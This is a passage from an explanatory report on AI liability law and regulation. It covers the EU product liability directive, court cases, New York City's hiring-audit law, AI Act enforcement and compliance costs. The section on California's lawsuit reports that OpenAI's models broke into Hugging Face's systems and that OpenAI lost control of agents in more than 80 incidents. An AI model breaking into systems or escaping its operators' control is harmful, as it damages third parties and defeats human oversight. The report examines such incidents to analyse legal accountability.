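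Suppose a court blames the firm for 50% of the harm, the hospital for 30% and the model maker for 20%, and the firm is bankrupt. Under joint liability, the patient can collect all €900,000 from the hospital or the model maker. Under fault-based sharing, which the jury applied to Tesla in *Benavides*, each party owes only its own share, so the patient loses the firm's €450,000. Joint liability protects victims better, but a company that was 20% to blame may have to pay the full amount.

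A negligence claim is of little use to the rejected applicant. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and she would have to show that a fair ranking would have got her the job. Discrimination law suits her better. In both the EU and the United States, she can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the exclusion was unintended, and the employer then has to justify it. However, these laws were written mainly with employers in mind, and it is less clear when she can sue the software firm.

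### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product.

The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly covers software. Its preamble includes AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software.

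Under the directive, "information" isn't a product. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, its maker could therefore argue that the harm came from the text rather than the software. The victim could reply that the software was made to write that text. The directive doesn't settle which argument should succeed.

Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. According to the preamble, discrimination or financial loss alone shouldn't trigger liability. The stroke patient is therefore covered, but the rejected applicant isn't. She might try to claim if the rejection caused her a recognised psychiatric illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a biased ranking made the tool unsafe.

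| Party | When it is liable | A possible defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer (the software firm) | The product was defective, even if the fault came from a component it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Component maker (the model maker) | Its component was defective and made the product defective | The product's design, or the manufacturer's instructions, caused the defect |
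| Modifier | It substantially modified the product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplied it or put it into service | The defect relates to a part the change didn't affect |

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. Where product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies, so the AI Act's definition will probably decide many cases. A hospital that retrained the stroke program in a way nobody had planned for might become liable as a manufacturer, even if it had not been careless.

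A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't do so if the cause was a software update within its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the model maker replaced its model with the firm's consent and the program began to miss strokes, the firm would be liable.

The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the firm owes the patient either, although the patient's own fault could. Under this rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe an injured bystander the whole loss. It would then have to recover the driver's share from the driver, if national law allowed it.

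### Proving a defect

The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But once she has shown enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the firm to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may matter for evidence such as several million lines of logs.

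The court must presume that the program was defective if:

- the firm fails to disclose the evidence
- the patient shows that the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use

If the injury is typical of an established defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

A further presumption seems designed for products like AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. This should help most in countries such as Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true. It adds less where "more likely than not" is already enough. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

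The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption based on safety rules. The act's high-risk requirements don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so before then the patient would have to show a breach of other rules, such as those on medical devices.

The parties may also dispute the firm's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. A neural network's rare failures are hard to predict, but the defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the firm knew. If testing on 30,000 more scans would have revealed the problem, the patient can argue that it was discoverable, even if no firm of that size would have paid for the extra testing. The directive lets countries remove this defence for particular products if that serves the public interest.

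### When the fault may lie in the model

The component maker's defence has a counterpart in the United States. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, the supplier of a sound component isn't liable merely because someone else built it into a dangerous product. A screw maker, for example, can't inspect every machine that contains its screws, and requiring it to do so would make screws very expensive. A supplier can become liable, however, if it took a substantial part in the product's design.

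Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it. In that respect a model maker is rather like the screw maker, but it may also advertise its model for almost any purpose, run it on its own servers and change it after the sale. The model may also perform most of the product's functions, if the software firm has added little more than a page of instructions and a user interface.

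It is also hard to say when a general-purpose model is defective. A screw is defective if it breaks below its stated strength, but an error rate that is harmless in a model that writes children's stories could be deadly in one that reads brain scans. The model maker could therefore argue that its model was fine and the firm chose the wrong component.

Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects rather than models, and looking at the whole "risk chain". For liability, this would support holding the software firm mainly responsible, since it chose the use. But one fault in a model could then bankrupt 200 small firms that could not correct it. A sensible compromise would let a model maker use the defence only if it had accurately described the model's limits to the firms that built on it.

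### Late national laws

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) surveyed their progress in September, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists the countries that have taken no publicly known steps. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the countries furthest ahead.

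| Latest reported stage | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Law adopted, or ahead of the countries with bills | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early work | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

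Some countries may have made progress since September. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it takes effect on 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

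Victims are worse off when a country is late in writing an EU directive into national law, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. A Spanish stroke patient would have to rely on existing Spanish law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or try to claim compensation from the Spanish state for the delay.

The directive mostly forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient, but it leaves them some choices. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft laws differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm, and disclosure. The law firm warns that victims may choose to sue in whichever country is most favourable.

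### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. The directive could have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, including victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

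EU equality law already narrows this gap by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although the employer's refusal to tell her anything could count as evidence. The withdrawn directive might have given a rejected applicant access to the hiring tool's test records.

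Members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to revive the idea. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The act does cover safety duties fully, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation.

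The Product Liability Directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, because Hugging Face is a company and because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei, who favours renewed rules. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well.

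### The vendor of a hiring tool: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He and three other named applicants are suing Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex.

In July 2024, a federal court in California let the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent go forward. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent. Workday's tools, however, allegedly did part of the employer's job by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

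In May 2025, the court let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, but only those whose applications went through AI features that the employer had switched on. Screening by criteria that the employer chose counts as the employer's own act. This distinction is sensible in principle but will be hard to apply if an employer's setting and Workday's algorithm produce a biased result together.

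*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called Workday's attempt to avoid California's civil rights laws "odd". The applicants have had less success getting evidence. They can't get data on other applicants from Workday because its contracts leave that data with the employers. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one tool were privileged because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice.

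That last ruling matters for any law that relies on testing, because a company that tests for bias through its lawyers can keep the results from the people it may have harmed. Employers can't count on seeing the results either. The court hasn't decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027 it will hear the applicants' request to run the case as a full class action.

### The deployer of a chatbot: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

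After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It found that Air Canada had been negligent because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

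The decision doesn't bind other courts, and nobody sued the company that built the chatbot. Still, another deployer would find the reasoning hard to argue against. It would be very odd if a company were less responsible for software that speaks to customers on its behalf than for a careless employee who does the same.

### The model maker: California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. It rejects descriptions of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI both designed and deployed the models, so it has no separate deployer or end user to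 blame.

The case rests on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. OpenAI told investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted 80 such incidents as violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 people misled by safety promises, they would total $500 million.

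OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Common practice is relevant to whether a company was careless, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932, an American appeals court found tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few other owners supplied them.

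Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Safety promises can create liability even where the law didn't require companies to make them. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also another reason to make them vague. The court hasn't ruled. Four organisations, including Public Citizen, have brought a similar claim against five AI companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

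### Should passing an audit protect a company?

Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence. A certificate may help the stroke software firm persuade a judge that its program was as safe as people could expect, but the patient can still win. Under the EU directive, compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect.

US law on medical devices sometimes goes much further. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. In 1996, the court had refused to give the same protection to devices that the FDA had merely cleared as substantially equivalent to older ones. The distinction makes sense, because the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on a clearance. Most AI devices have only been cleared, so their makers don't get this protection.

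As Senator Jerry McNerney first introduced it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let AI developers volunteer for certification by state-approved private bodies. Certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 proposed giving developers immunity from some claims over professionals' use of their models if they published technical details of those models.

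Whether such a bargain makes people safer depends on what the certifier demands. Suppose a program does $2 million of harm a year, and a fix that costs $1.2 million a year would prevent 80% of it. Suppose also that certification is free and that every victim would sue and win if the law allowed it.

| Rule | Does the company fix the program? | Company pays | Victims bear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
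| Ordinary liability | Yes | $1.6 million | Nothing |
| Shield, and the certifier doesn't require the fix | No | Nothing | $2 million |
| Shield, and the certifier requires the fix | Yes | $1.2 million | $400,000 |

In this example, victims never do better under the shield than under ordinary liability. Supporters of the shield can fairly reply that liability rarely works as well as the example assumes. But if only a quarter of victims would recover anything, the company would expect to pay $500,000 if it did nothing, so it wouldn't spend $1.2 million to earn the shield. A voluntary shield attracts companies that already fear lawsuits, and it does little about harms that seldom reach court, such as biased rankings.

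The shield would also make a lenient certifier more valuable. A company facing $2 million a year in claims could afford to pay a great deal for an easy certificate, which would worsen auditors' existing conflict of interest.

The case for the bargain is stronger if courts often wrongly rule against careful firms. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in Colorado's abandoned 2024 act, would give these firms some protection while still letting a victim show that the certifier missed something. A legislature could also limit the shield to the risks that the certifier examined.

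An EU country couldn't copy SB 813 for injuries that the Product Liability Directive covers. The directive forbids national laws and contracts from limiting what a liable company owes the victim.

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears a loss. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the stroke software firm had paid its model maker €50,000 in that period, it might recover only that much of the €900,000 it owed the patient, even if the model caused all the harm.

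Losses usually fall on the party with less bargaining power. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. The EU directive wouldn't help those clients, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. But suppliers sometimes accept more risk to win customers. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over its AI assistants' output, provided they used its safeguards.

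The directive lets a manufacturer agree never to reclaim its losses from a small company that supplied defective software, which could help a start-up sell to a large customer. Colorado, by contrast, generally stops companies from using contracts to shift the cost of their own discrimination.

### How insurers responded

Insurance can help ensure that a firm that promises to pay for harm has the money to do so, but AI is hard to insure because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 software firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a €900,000 claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and €9 million in losses. If the firms all depend on one model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the average loss is the same, but a year in which the model fails costs the insurer €900 million.

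Some insurers reacted by limiting their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a trade press release, warns insurance brokers that the new product liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

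Other companies saw a market for AI insurance. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI systems that perform badly, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining safety standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. With this approach, a good audit can make insurance cheaper or easier to get, even if it provides no defence in court.

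If the software firm has no insurance and goes bankrupt, the patient may still be able to collect from the model maker or the hospital. If neither is liable, the directive allows countries to compensate her through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to set one up.

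## Whether mandates are obeyed and enforced

Most laws that require AI tests or audits are too new to show whether companies will obey them. New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Researchers and state auditors have since checked what employers published and what officials did to enforce the law.

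### What New York makes employers measure

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) binds employers and employment agencies, but not the vendors that build hiring tools. An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

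The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.75 for women. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss the bias that matters most to applicants. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each group could score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 and 150 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

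Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It doesn't adopt the "four-fifths rule" from the 1978 federal guidelines, which treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that city guidance confirms employers needn't act on the results. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can therefore publish it and keep using the tool.

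That employer would still be taking a legal risk. New York State's amended anti-discrimination law can require the employer to show that a practice with unequal effects is necessary for the business and that no less discriminatory practice would work. Federal agencies are less likely to intervene, because President Trump told them in April 2025 to give low priority to claims about unequal effects. But a rejected applicant could use a published audit as evidence, so publishing one may expose an employer to lawsuits it would otherwise avoid.

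### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. It can use the same tool without an audit if it changes the weights, which outsiders can't see, to 30%, 35% and 35%.

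Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A missing report doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some employers send the notice by email or post the audit where few people would look. Others may have an audit but keep it private because they fear a lawsuit.

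The maximum penalties look substantial. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The total could be higher if the city counted each applicant who received no notice as a separate violation. At $500 each, 5,000 applicants would bring it to $2.5 million.

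If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would pay for it only when the chance of a $547,500 fine for skipping it exceeded about 4%. The chance would have to be higher still for the employer to publish a result that could help someone sue.

Some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. That helps applicants if the tools were biased. But the people who now read the applications may be biased too, and no law requires employers to measure their bias.

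### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data for others to check.

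In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of the 386 published ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one below 0.8.

A single low ratio can also be due to chance. In the sample audit in the city's rules, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of these unstable figures, but then nobody checks how the tool treats those groups.

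Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor has to leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* known members of a group were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

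Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women (360 of 1,000), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 360/1,200, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.17.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Even 28% is a lot of uncertainty for a document that some vendors present as proof of fairness.

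Some audits barely tested the tool they were meant to assess. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few records. One set of test data consisted of randomly generated scores, and another produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Even real data can mislead, because auditors may combine records from several employers and jobs. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and the same numbers apply for nursing jobs:

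| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Nursing | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Combined | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An audit that combines the figures for two jobs can look perfect even when the tool discriminates in both. Requiring separate figures for each job would help, although the smaller samples would produce more results due to chance.

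### How the city enforced the law

The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly deals with things like misleading prices. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Mayuga added that the department hadn't received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

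The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice may not know about the tool. Complaining was also difficult. When staff of the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

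In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving such things as the quality and independence of the companies' audits and whether the results were properly posted. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

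The 17 violations are unproven. But all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review left out employers that had published none.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law lets the city's lawyers go to court without waiting for a complaint. Even so, an investigator would have to find out how much weight an employer gives a score, and the employer could change that weight before anyone asked.

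The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check that audits are renewed and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 cases. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

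Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But pricing and subscriptions have also been early priorities, and no fine under Local Law 144 has been publicly reported.

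### Whether the EU can do better

The EU's AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. Officials can check the register of tools that designers have exempted from the high-risk rules. If they disagree with an exemption, they can order the designer to comply, and they can fine designers that misclassified a tool to avoid the rules. They can also demand a designer's documentation and data. New York, by contrast, can regulate employers in the city but has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

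The act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing theirs. It requires governments to give these authorities enough money and expertise, without specifying how much. A country could repeat New York's mistake by giving the job to an existing regulator with no AI specialists. The rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record of compliance with them yet.

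Each country sets its own penalties below the act's ceilings. Large companies face the higher of a fixed amount and a share of worldwide turnover, and small companies the lower:

| Breach | Ceiling | Company with €2 billion turnover | Firm with €3 million turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI in a banned way | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €210,000 |
| Breaking the high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €90,000 |
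| Giving authorities false information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €30,000 |

European data protection law offers some evidence on how authorities use such powers. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. But noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints, calculated from official figures that only about 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. Many complaints don't deserve a fine, but a company that expects a 1.3% chance of a €60 million fine would spend at most €780,000 to avoid it.

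The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, and can fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. It gained its full powers only in August 2026 and has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, a faster start than New York's. It has only a few large model makers to watch, but each can afford more lawyers than the AI Office has safety staff.

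### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the EU had finished writing the AI Act. In a study funded by the European Commission, researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) listed the tasks that compliance would require, worked out how long each would take and multiplied the hours by wages. They estimated that for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build, compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17%, if the company did none of this work already. The Commission's proposal gave a lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance.

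A quality management system costs much more. The study estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up from nothing, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Setting one up would take 6% to 11% of a year's revenue for a software firm with €3 million in sales, but about 0.1% for a firm with a hundred times the sales. The act's simpler version for small firms should reduce the gap.

The small firm can be fined at most €90,000 for breaking the high-risk duties, less than half the lowest cost estimate for a new quality system. If fines were its only concern, it might prefer to break the law. But an authority can also take the tool off the market, which would probably worry the firm more.

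The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that takes money from technology companies, used the study's figures to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the prediction applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If 10% of systems were high-risk, the same calculation would give about €3 billion. The center also warned that a company with €10 million in turnover could pay €400,000, which is roughly the highest estimate for a new quality system plus a year's maintenance.

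None of these figures measures what companies actually spent. They also leave out launches delayed by paperwork, and the benefits of finding faults before customers do.

Research on the EU's data protection law suggests that fixed costs and legal risk can help large companies. Economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect in 2018. The websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of that year, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. Employers could prefer a well-known vendor of hiring tools because they trust it to handle the legal work.

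Tomkowitz (2026) submitted testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce against a set of new AI bills in New York City (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The testimony argues that the bills could impose significant burdens "without commensurate benefits for consumers", and that most small businesses in New York worry about having to follow different laws in different states. Wanting clear standards before enforcement starts is reasonable, but a survey of concerns doesn't show how much compliance would cost.

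### What delay costs

Postponing a law saves companies money but leaves people unprotected for longer. If maintaining the quality system for a hiring tool costs a firm €71,400 a year, the EU's sixteen-month delay saves it about €95,000. If the tool screens 100,000 applicants in that time, and the rules would have spared 1% of them a wrongful rejection, the firm saves about €95 for each person harmed, which few people would think worth the harm.

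The result changes if most tools are fair. If only one tool in 50 had this fault, the 50 firms together would save about €4,800 for each person harmed. The economy also loses less than the rejected applicant does, because someone else usually gets the job. And without the technical standards, firms might have spent the money on the wrong precautions. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how many tools are biased, and New York's audits are too incomplete to give a good estimate.

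### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding.

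An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and by early December 2026 neither had struck down the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the xAI lawsuit, which the Justice Department supports, has put enforcement of Colorado's act on hold. In Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, while Anthropic's draft would override some of them.

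States have continued to regulate in the meantime. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and requires them to notify workers. Unlike New York City's law, it bans the discrimination itself, but enforcement still depends on someone detecting it.

A single federal standard would make compliance cheaper for a firm that sells in all 50 states, and the saving would matter most to small firms. But a ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them, like the one the House passed, would cancel the Illinois audits of frontier developers before the first one took place.
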